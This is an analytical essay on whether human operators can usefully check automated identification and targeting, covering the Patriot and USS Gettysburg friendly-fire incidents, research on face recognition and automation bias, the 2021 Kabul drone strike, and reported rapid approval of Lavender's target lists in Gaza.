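Patriot performed well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Commanders feared chemical warheads and wanted missiles intercepted at high altitude, which left crews less time to check classifications. A crew that habitually vetoed the system's classifications would have let some of these missiles through.

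After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the specific engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Hawley also warns that in a mass attack, operators who trust the system too little and insist on checking every track would be overwhelmed.

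Some remedies took none of the crew's time during an engagement. The British inquiry recommended tighter criteria for classifying a target as a missile, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The RAF's commander-in-chief recommended a transponder check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army added oversight of engagement decisions and began to teach trainees how to query the system about a classification. By 2017, though, it had not made training much longer, and Hawley reported that crews still made the same kinds of mistake in tests when events did not follow the script.

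### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship had identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. One missile destroyed the first jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

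American aircraft had attacked Houthi targets hours before, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF equipment, which identifies friendly aircraft, had failed on and off for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know about the IFF fault. They were therefore likely to treat the lack of a friendly reply as stronger evidence of an enemy than it was, as the Patriot crew had done, but this time the faulty equipment was on the ship that fired.

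Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the crew had tagged the two jets "unknown". The Navy redacted much of its investigation, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether software or a person first classified the jets as missiles.

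The investigators blamed the captain much more than the British inquiry had blamed the Patriot crew. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", given everything available to the crew. They also thought the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's systems and had failed to voice concerns. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, meaning that subordinates did not press their objections.

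Someone outside the ship called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so a faster order might have been too late for the first jet. It would have mattered more if the ship had gone on to fire at the third jet.

The Navy relieved the captain, but investigators also described conditions he had not created. Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had no part in planning that night's strikes. When commanders reassigned strike aircraft to air defence, the captain was surprised and called his superiors with concerns. The IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy told TWZ that it had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Vice Admiral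 George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group, and that a proper assessment would have encouraged people to question more.

### The Iran war, 2026

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter launched three missiles. One of the Iranian drones hit a base and killed six Americans, so the Kuwaitis had good reason to fear what was coming towards them.

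Janes says the single-fighter account is uncorroborated. If the account is right, a pilot made the mistake, and the case resembles the Patriot cases less than the phrase "air defences" suggests. Both aircraft types carry IFF equipment, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) calls the failure to identify the F-15Es the most important open question.

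On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that this assessment is preliminary and that the incident followed Iranian drone and missile launches in the area. According to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026), it brought the number of American fighters lost to friendly fire in the war to at least four. Investigators have not yet said publicly what the people who fired saw on their displays, or whether a transponder had failed again.

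## A face match against someone who knows the face

The Patriot crews had only radar tracks to judge, so they could not have recognised the pilot. Face recognition software proposes a name from a picture, and the operator may have met the person it names. If the operator disputes the match, the weight that objection deserves depends partly on how the software made the match and partly on how well people recognise faces. People recognise faces they know far better than those of strangers.

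### How the software arrives at a match

The software finds a face in an image, crops it and straightens it. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features, such as the width of a nose, so an operator can't tell from them why two faces matched.

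The software compares two faces by calculating a similarity score from their vectors. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the vectors *a* and *b* point the same way and close to 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. Like other classifier scores, it is not a probability. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) gives a research system's scores on 78 pairs of photographs. The 39 pairs of different people scored between −0.12 and 0.39, and the 39 pairs of the same person scored between 0.42 and 0.84. With a threshold of 0.4, the system got every pair right, though some scores were close to the threshold.

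A passport gate compares a face with one photograph, while a search compares it with every photograph in a stored collection, called a gallery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, distinguishes two kinds of search in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). An investigation search has no threshold score and returns the closest faces in order, so it always produces a top match, even if the person in the picture is not in the gallery. An identification search returns only faces that score above a threshold, so it can return none.

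A larger gallery is more likely to contain a look-alike because each face in it is another chance for a false match. If *f* is the probability that two strangers' photographs score above the threshold, and the gallery holds *N* faces, then a search for someone who isn't in it returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. If *f* is one in a million, that probability is about 1% with 10,000 faces, 10% with 100,000 and 63% with a million. Even with the 10,000-face gallery, if 5,000 people who aren't in it walk past a checkpoint's cameras in a day, about 50 of them will be falsely matched.

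The formula assumes that the faces are unrelated, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, point out that algorithms more readily confuse people of the same sex, age and race. The men on a wanted list from one district are largely alike in these ways, and some have brothers who may resemble them.

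Checking the results of a search is therefore harder than comparing two random faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight closest to each applicant. In half of the lists they replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Students had to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant wasn't there, and spent about ten seconds on each list. They were right on 45% of the lists for adult applicants and 39% for children. Someone who always answered "not there" would have been right on half the lists but would never have caught a fraud.

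In a second experiment, passport staff who used the software at work did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored about 20 percentage points higher than either group. Training and selection can evidently help, but the sample was small, and the military would need such examiners on duty when the match arrived.

### Accuracy in tests and in war

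The software has improved greatly. White and colleagues recount a NIST test in which leading algorithms searched 1.6 million police mugshots and placed the right person among the top ten for 80% to 97% of targets. In August 2025 an algorithm from the American company ROC led the Western vendors in a search of 1.6 million faces, using pictures from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that the algorithm failed to put the right person first in just below 0.001 percent of searches. NIST publishes these rates as fractions, so the true figure is more likely just below 0.1%, or one search in a thousand.

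An algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of targets in 2024 under a stricter rule that also fixed the false positive rate, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, another vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced a top performance in the latest round.

Miss rates measure how often a system fails to find someone who is on the list. Most people at a checkpoint are not on the list, so the rate that matters to them is the false-positive rate, which depends on the threshold the army has chosen. In the example above, doubling the list would also roughly double the number of wrong stops, even if the miss rate stayed the same.

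The test pictures are also far better than much of what cameras capture in a war. A blurred, distant or sideways picture contains less detail that distinguishes one person from another. Two pictures of the same man then tend to score lower, and the narrow gap between 0.39 and 0.42 in the example from Hua and colleagues can close. Whoever sets the threshold has to accept more misses or more false positives. Even in the mugshot tests, miss rates fell for every algorithm after NIST (2021) removed some unsuitable pictures, mostly side views, faces in tattoos or on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on a wall behind the subject.

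The headline figures do not cover drone footage. Corsight, an Israeli company, advertises that its software needs less than half of a face, and its president has written that it works in darkness and at extreme angles, including from drones. The Israeli army used the software in Gaza. In The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), an army officer said it struggled with grainy footage and obscured faces, and could not always identify dead people with injured faces. The army added Google Photos, which officers found better at recognising people from a small part of the face.

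### Familiar faces and strangers' faces

A person who knows the target can help most when the footage is bad. *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) used clips from a cheap security camera at the door of the psychology department in Glasgow. The clips lasted about four seconds and showed 20 lecturers who did not know at the time that they would be part of an experiment. Three groups of 20 people took part: psychology students whom all the lecturers had taught, students from other departments, and police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service.

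Each person watched ten of the clips twice. They then saw good photographs of all 20 lecturers and rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that each had appeared in the clips. The psychology students made few mistakes and often used the ends of the scale. The other students could barely tell the lecturers they had seen from those they hadn't, and the police officers did no better.

The psychology students had some extra help, because they could name a lecturer in the video and remember the name, and they probably expected to see their own lecturers at that door. But in a second experiment, 25 psychology students only had to identify the person in each clip, and they still did well. Recognition was slightly worse when the researchers covered the body or broke up the movement. When they covered the head, students who had not yet seen that person in another clip almost always failed, although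 they could still see the person's build, clothes and walk.

A drone camera overhead may show only a man's hat, shoulders and stride, the cues that failed in Glasgow. An operator who knows him well could fail to recognise him in such footage, and would have weaker grounds for insisting that the figure is someone else.

*Variability in photos of the same face* (Jenkins, White and colleagues, 2011) helps explain why people do so badly with faces they don't know. Participants sorted 40 photographs from the internet, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities, into one pile per person. Twenty British students who didn't know the women made a median of 7.5 piles, with one making 16, and none sorted the photographs correctly. Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew the faces made a median of two piles, and nearly all sorted the photographs perfectly.

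The British students rarely put the two women in the same pile, but they mistook changes in lighting, expression and hairstyle for different people. An operator who has never met the target is liable to make the same mistake when comparing a file photograph with a frame of video, so "it doesn't look like him" is a weak objection from a stranger. It carries more weight from a neighbour, particularly one who can say who the man actually is.

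Professional experience with strangers' faces does not make up for not knowing the face. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) sent students to the desks of 30 Australian passport officers, who had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the person in front of them. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The conditions favoured the officers, because the photographs were only days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor from a small group of students, whereas real impostors can look for a closer resemblance.

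Length of service made no difference to accuracy. White and colleagues suggest that officers can't improve with practice because they seldom learn whether they were right, a problem shared by soldiers who veto strikes. But some individuals scored 100% on the tests and others under 70%, where guessing would give 50%, so an army could gain a good deal by testing people before giving them the job.

Haste and long shifts add errors. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) had 80 students compare 200 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. On-screen gauges pushed them to average between two and ten seconds per pair. At two seconds, they spotted only 58% of the pairs that showed different people. Regardless of the pace, that figure fell from 74% in the first fifth of the session to 53% in the last, while accuracy on pairs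 of the same person rose from 66% to 81%. The students had drifted towards answering "same" rather than become worse at telling faces apart. A reviewer who confirms matches all day could do the same.

### When the software answers first

All those people judged faces unaided. A military reviewer usually sees the software's answer beside the pictures, and several experiments have measured how much such an answer influences people's judgements.

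In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) labelled 210 pairs of faces "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and the rest were "unresolved". They told one group of 30 students to ignore the labels and another 30 to check each pair carefully before deciding.

| Instruction and type of pair | Correct with a right label | Correct when "unresolved" | Correct with a wrong label |
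|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check carefully, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check carefully, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The bottom row is closest to a wrong match in targeting. The software has declared two different men to be the same person, and a careful reviewer misses the mistake about half the time. In a third experiment, the students saw no wrong labels until the last part of the session. A wrong label then lowered their accuracy on pairs of different people by 39 percentage points. Each student saw only one such pair, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it fits the finding that users check a reliable system less.

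Howard and colleagues gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with a label supposedly from a computer, a label supposedly from a person, or no label. Volunteers wrongly matched 25% of the pairs showing different people when they were labelled "same" and 17% when they were labelled "different", compared with 19% when there was no label. The labels had the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people than said they distrusted computers.

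The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory to separate eyesight from bias. Both use *H*, the share of same-person pairs that someone correctly calls the same, and *F*, the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call the same. The function *z* converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations. Sensitivity, *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well the person tells the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures how much resemblance they require before answering "same". The labels made no clear difference to sensitivity. The criterion was 0.16 with no label, but it fell to 0.05 after "same", meaning that people required less resemblance, and rose to 0.27 after "different". Telling people to look harder may therefore do little to reduce the labels' effect.

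Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks covered part of the face. A scarf or a blurred frame, which also makes a face harder to see, might well have a similar effect.

This does not make human vetoes of face matches a good idea in general. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of unfamiliar faces for two, five or ten seconds, asked whether each pair matched, and then let them revise their answer after seeing a simulated system's answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. They scored 65% alone and 79% with its help, so they would have done much better by always agreeing with it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes the same pattern in five earlier experiments, in which people overturned the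 system's correct answers and missed its errors.

When the system in Hua's experiment was wrong, its advice reduced people's accuracy by 44% of its starting value at two seconds and by 31% at ten. The difference could be chance, because the system made only two errors at each speed. People who had been guessing changed a right answer to a wrong one on 33% of these pairs, while those who had answered "definitely" did so on about 7%. Someone who recognises a neighbour would presumably answer "definitely" too, but the experiments did not test this because they used strangers' faces. Confidence is also a poor guide with strangers, since participants who answered "definitely" before seeing any advice were wrong about a quarter of the time.

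Combining separate judgements works better than asking a person to approve the machine's. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compares ratings from people and four algorithms on the same difficult pairs of faces. The newest algorithm, from 2017, scored above the median forensic examiner. Averaging several examiners' ratings was substantially more accurate than using one examiner's, and averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners'. The examiner's and the algorithm's ratings were made independently, so mistakes in one did not influence the other.

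An army could apply this by asking an operator who the man is before showing the software's answer. It could also choose "super-recognisers" as operators, people with an exceptional natural gift for faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared them with forensic examiners. The super-recognisers were as accurate, but they decided fast, with high confidence, and leaned towards answering "same person". A false "same person" answer is the more dangerous error when a match can lead to an attack.

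### Gaza and Ukraine

Israel's face recognition programme in Gaza began as a search for hostages after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. During the ground offensive, the army increasingly used it to find people with ties to Hamas and other armed groups. Soldiers carried cameras with the software and set up more along the roads Palestinians were taking to flee south. The New York Times reports that the programme picked out hundreds of people. One Israeli officer told the paper that the programme had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants, but nobody has published a count or an error rate.

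In the best-documented case, the match was correct. On 19 November 2023 the poet Mosab Abu Toha was walking through a checkpoint with his family, carrying his three-year-old son, when soldiers called him out of the crowd. He had shown no identification. Half an hour later they called him by his full name, blindfolded him and took him away for interrogation. Three Israeli intelligence officials said that cameras had scanned his face and a program had found him on a list of wanted people.

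The software identified Abu Toha correctly; the problem was that he was on the list. Someone in his home town, Beit Lahia, had named him as a Hamas operative, and the officials said his file contained no specific intelligence to explain the connection. Abu Toha denies any link to Hamas and says soldiers beat him, held him for two days and then told him his interrogation had been a mistake. The army said at the time that it had intelligence about contacts between several civilians and terrorist organisations.

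An acquaintance had apparently put Abu Toha on the list. He credits his release to a campaign by journalists who knew him at *The New Yorker*, for which he wrote, and other publications. The army had detained him, which gave them two days to object. If a drone had found the same face and a commander had ordered a strike, their objections would have come too late.

Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview AI, an American search engine for faces, in March 2022. Reuters reported then that the company had offered it for free and that its gallery held more than two billion pictures from the Russian social network VKontakte. Ukrainian officials used it to identify dead Russian soldiers and contact their families. The company also proposed it for vetting people at checkpoints, and critics warned that a wrong match there could get a civilian killed. No confirmed case appears to be public,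 though a wartime government has little reason to publish one.

Most public accounts of facial recognition in the two wars concern detention, questioning and identifying the dead. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, legal scholar Emelie Andersin discusses its use for targeting. Poor light, movement and awkward angles make false positives more likely in Gaza, and the software could wrongly match a civilian to a known militant in data that feeds a targeting system. Even a correct match establishes only who someone is, not whether the law allows an attack on them.

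There is no known public record of an operator stopping a strike because they personally knew the person the software had matched. Such vetoes may have happened in secret, and the person spared would probably never hear of it. They may also be rare, because an analyst at a distant base is unlikely to have met anyone on the screen. The case for familiarity in targeting therefore rests on experiments with lecturers and celebrities, and on strikes in which nobody involved knew the target.

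### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was one of those. Three days earlier, during the evacuation of the city, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. According to intelligence reports, another attack was imminent and the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. On the morning of the 29th, drone crews began following a white Corolla after it stopped at a building they associated with ISIS-K.

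The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation based in California. For about eight hours the crews watched him drive other men around the city and load containers into the car. They mistook the containers for explosives. Late in the afternoon he pulled into the courtyard of his home, and a drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

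General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike" three days later. Reporters at the *New York Times* then retraced Ahmadi's day and found security-camera footage of him filling containers with water at his office. The other men were colleagues he was driving. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, admitted that the strike had been a mistake and said that Ahmadi was unlikely to have been connected with ISIS-K.

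No classifier is known to have picked out Ahmadi. People chose the car and watched it for hours. By the afternoon they knew a great deal about where he had been, but none of them had known him the day before, so they couldn't tell whether his day was ordinary or suspicious. A colleague would have recognised the errands. Giving lifts and loading containers would look much the same from the air whether the driver was an aid worker or a bomber, so seeing him do these things should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Yet the people watching grew more confident without testing their original suspicion.

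In November 2021, the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported that he had found no violation of the law, including the law of war, and called the strike an honest mistake. He blamed execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The Kabul crews fell into a pattern similar to that of the Vincennes crew, even though they had most of a day to reconsider and the Vincennes crew had only minutes. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, though a viewer who knew to look could see it.

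He recommended procedures against confirmation bias, such as giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging its conclusions. He also wanted the cell to share information better, both internally and with its supporting units, and called for a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike. A challenger could have usefully asked how many other white Corollas were on the road and what an innocent driver would have done differently, but would not have known Ahmadi either. Somebody would have had to trace the car or the office to the aid organisation and ask about the driver.

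The crews believed they had no time for enquiries. The danger was real, and ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport the next morning. But the crews had followed the car for eight hours before the situation became urgent in the last few minutes, and enquiries could have gone on during that time without delaying a decision. The Pentagon decided in December 2021 not to punish anyone involved.

### What an acquaintance can get wrong

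Someone who had known Ahmadi could probably have prevented the strike, but acquaintances make mistakes too. They may confuse the person they know with someone who looks similar, such as a cousin. In the second Glasgow experiment, the students failed to reject about 8% of the strangers in the clips, even with unlimited time to answer.

Familiarity also comes in degrees. Jenkins and colleagues asked 20 students to rate how well 480 photographs of 40 British celebrities resembled them. Celebrities whom more of the students knew got higher likeness ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers think that people accept a wider range of pictures as they get to know a face. An operator who met a man twice at a checkpoint has learned less of that range than the man's neighbour has, and may reject a true match because the man has grown a beard. Years apart make recognition harder still, because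 the face has changed since the operator last saw it.

An acquaintance may also have reasons to lie. A man may deny recognising his brother-in-law, or may be too quick to recognise an enemy. The army in Gaza asked Palestinian prisoners to name members of Hamas in their own communities, and a prisoner under interrogation might offer a rival's name, or any name at all. A superior can guard against some of this by asking for details before revealing what is in the file. Someone who knows the man should be able to say where he lives or whom he married, and staff can check the answers. These checks are better at catching someone who falsely claims to know the man than someone who does know him and accuses him falsely.

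The most serious limit is that recognising a man does not establish what he does now. If the file says that a baker from the operator's old district has since joined an armed group, an operator who says "I know him, he's a baker" confirms the face match but does not answer the accusation. The operator's knowledge would count for more if it included a conversation with the baker last week, or the fact that the informant who named the baker owed him money. The same limit applied in Abu Toha's case, because even a perfect face match could only connect him to a list on which somebody had already put his name.

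## Lavender in Gaza: approving names in seconds

An acquaintance had apparently put Mosab Abu Toha on the list that the checkpoint cameras searched, but the Israeli military also had software, called Lavender, that proposed suspects. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The military rejects the officers' account.

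### From surveillance data to a score

In earlier wars the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank and find out where he lived and when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever his rank. It didn't know who many of them were. A senior officer, identified only as B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

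AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of the article, including the officers' description of how the software worked. Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Engineers trained it on data about known members, and it then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else.

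A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, describes a machine similar to Lavender without naming it. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though civilians in a war also change phones and addresses.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by a Unit 8200 officer and concluded that it described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers give a program some confirmed members of a group and a much larger, unlabelled mix of civilians and undiscovered militants. The program can learn who resembles the known members, but to turn resemblance into a probability, the engineers also have to estimate how many members they have yet to find.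 If B. is right that Israel had not tracked the junior ranks, the engineers had little to base that estimate on. The known members' data may also have looked different from a junior member's.

People set the threshold above which someone became a possible target, and could change it. Once Lavender had marked a man, officers could add him to a tracking program called Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when he entered his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. It also warned that phone location data is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular house. A third system, Habsora or "the Gospel", proposes buildings to attack.

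### What "90% accurate" meant

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

The sample came from people the software had already selected, so the other 10% is the share of matches that were wrong. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people, but only about 0.16% of the Gazans who were not militants.

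The sample was large enough. If staff checked 300 names, for example, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. There is more reason to doubt that the result applied to the whole list. B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 names and that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, the machine flagged civil defence workers and police officers. A sample drawn under a narrower definition would not have measured those errors.

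The check also depended on what staff counted as affiliation. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender objected that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. He thought this made the software more likely to select civilians, because it had learned from people who communicated like civilians. Others said it sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

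Staff could have used such mistakes to correct the software during the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, found no sign of a process for doing so.

### Twenty seconds for a name

The officers said the only required check on the identity of a suspected junior militant was whether the person was a man. There are no women in the two groups' military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he did not need long to tell a male voice from a female one: "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". He checked dozens of targets a day and thought he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

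At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. According to the version in the NZ Herald, vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, and about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. The table shows how long the full list would take at different speeds; the 20-minute row is an invented middle case.

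| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | One officer, eight hours a day | 300 officers, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 26 days | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 231 days | 6 hours |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 hours | 1,542 days | 5 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 23,125 days | 77 days |

The last column is too optimistic, since some of the 300 had other work and the analysts also vetted buildings. But even if only 100 of them had checked names, spending 20 minutes on each name would have taken about two weeks. B.'s own figures suggest that he was not short of time, because checking 60 names at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. A shortage of staff may explain why the army could not spend five hours on every junior suspect, but it does not explain why the checks lasted only 20 seconds.

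In 20 seconds an officer could listen to a voice and perhaps read a name and a score. The officer could not read the suspect's messages, find out who had been carrying the phone that week, or check whether the suspect had left Hamas. Telling apart two men with the same name would usually take longer too.

The check improved the list slightly, because it removed women without removing any real militants. It caught the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this second kind, and that the army would bomb such a man in his house with his family.

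Approval still depended on an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. Two officers said the army set the permitted number in advance, at up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant. The limit fell to five for a time and then rose again. GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault* cites a separate New York Times report that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Approving a strike on a misidentified man could therefore kill many other people too.

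The estimates could be crude. A soldier told the Post that for one campaign against about 50 buildings, his unit estimated how many residents remained by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower and dividing by the district's usual population. A building showed green if the result was 25% or less. The formula did not account for dead batteries or children without phones.

### The demand for targets

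B. said that officers were under constant pressure: "Bring us more targets." On days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. It made sense to him then, but he later thought it was a serious decision for someone at his level.

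The pressure to strike more targets reportedly began with Israel's leaders. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an account from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. That total includes buildings, and the number of targets that came from Lavender is not public.

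The Patriot crews had a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them. A junior militant asleep at home rarely requires so quick a decision, so commanders could have allowed more time for most of these names. But Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that finding and removing enemy capabilities faster would shorten the war and reduce casualties. An officer who defended the use of Lavender thought a full investigation was worthwhile only for senior commanders. For junior militants, he was willing to accept the machine's margin of error and the risk of attacking by mistake.

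B. had a more personal reason. Everyone he worked with had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This is a serious argument for a classifier, because a grieving reviewer may see militants where there are none, while the software gives the same data the same score whoever is on duty. But people in the same state of grief set the threshold and the number of civilians the army could kill, and the software's consistency did not restrain those decisions. B. himself called the early atmosphere "painful and vindictive".

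By their account, the officers knew that about one match in ten was wrong and had permission to accept it, although their behaviour looks like automation bias. They said they had to treat Lavender's decision more or less as an order. Kahn and colleagues regard overreliance on such systems as mainly human error, except where official procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without critical thinking. If the testimony is accurate, that exception applies to Lavender, and warning individual officers about automation bias would have changed little.

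### Who could have known the man

Neighbours and relatives in Gaza were the people most likely to know a junior Hamas member, or the civilian who now had his phone. Inside the Israeli system, the closest substitutes were officers who ran informants and Arabic-speaking analysts who had followed a family or district for years. They might have known that a suspect drove an ambulance, or that his brother had taken over his phone.

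According to the Post, soldiers originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. Some soldiers in the Gaza division who were poorly trained in using the software attacked people without any confirmation, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. One person familiar with the work thought that requiring only one piece of intelligence was reasonable in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work."

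The Post's sources also described changes in Unit 8200 that had begun before the war. By October 2023, engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of the unit, twice the share a decade earlier, and its leaders had cut Arabic specialists. An internal audit found that some language software misunderstood slang. Two former senior leaders said it had become harder for junior analysts to take a warning directly to top commanders, which they considered a significant reason why the attack of 7 October surprised Israel. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time.

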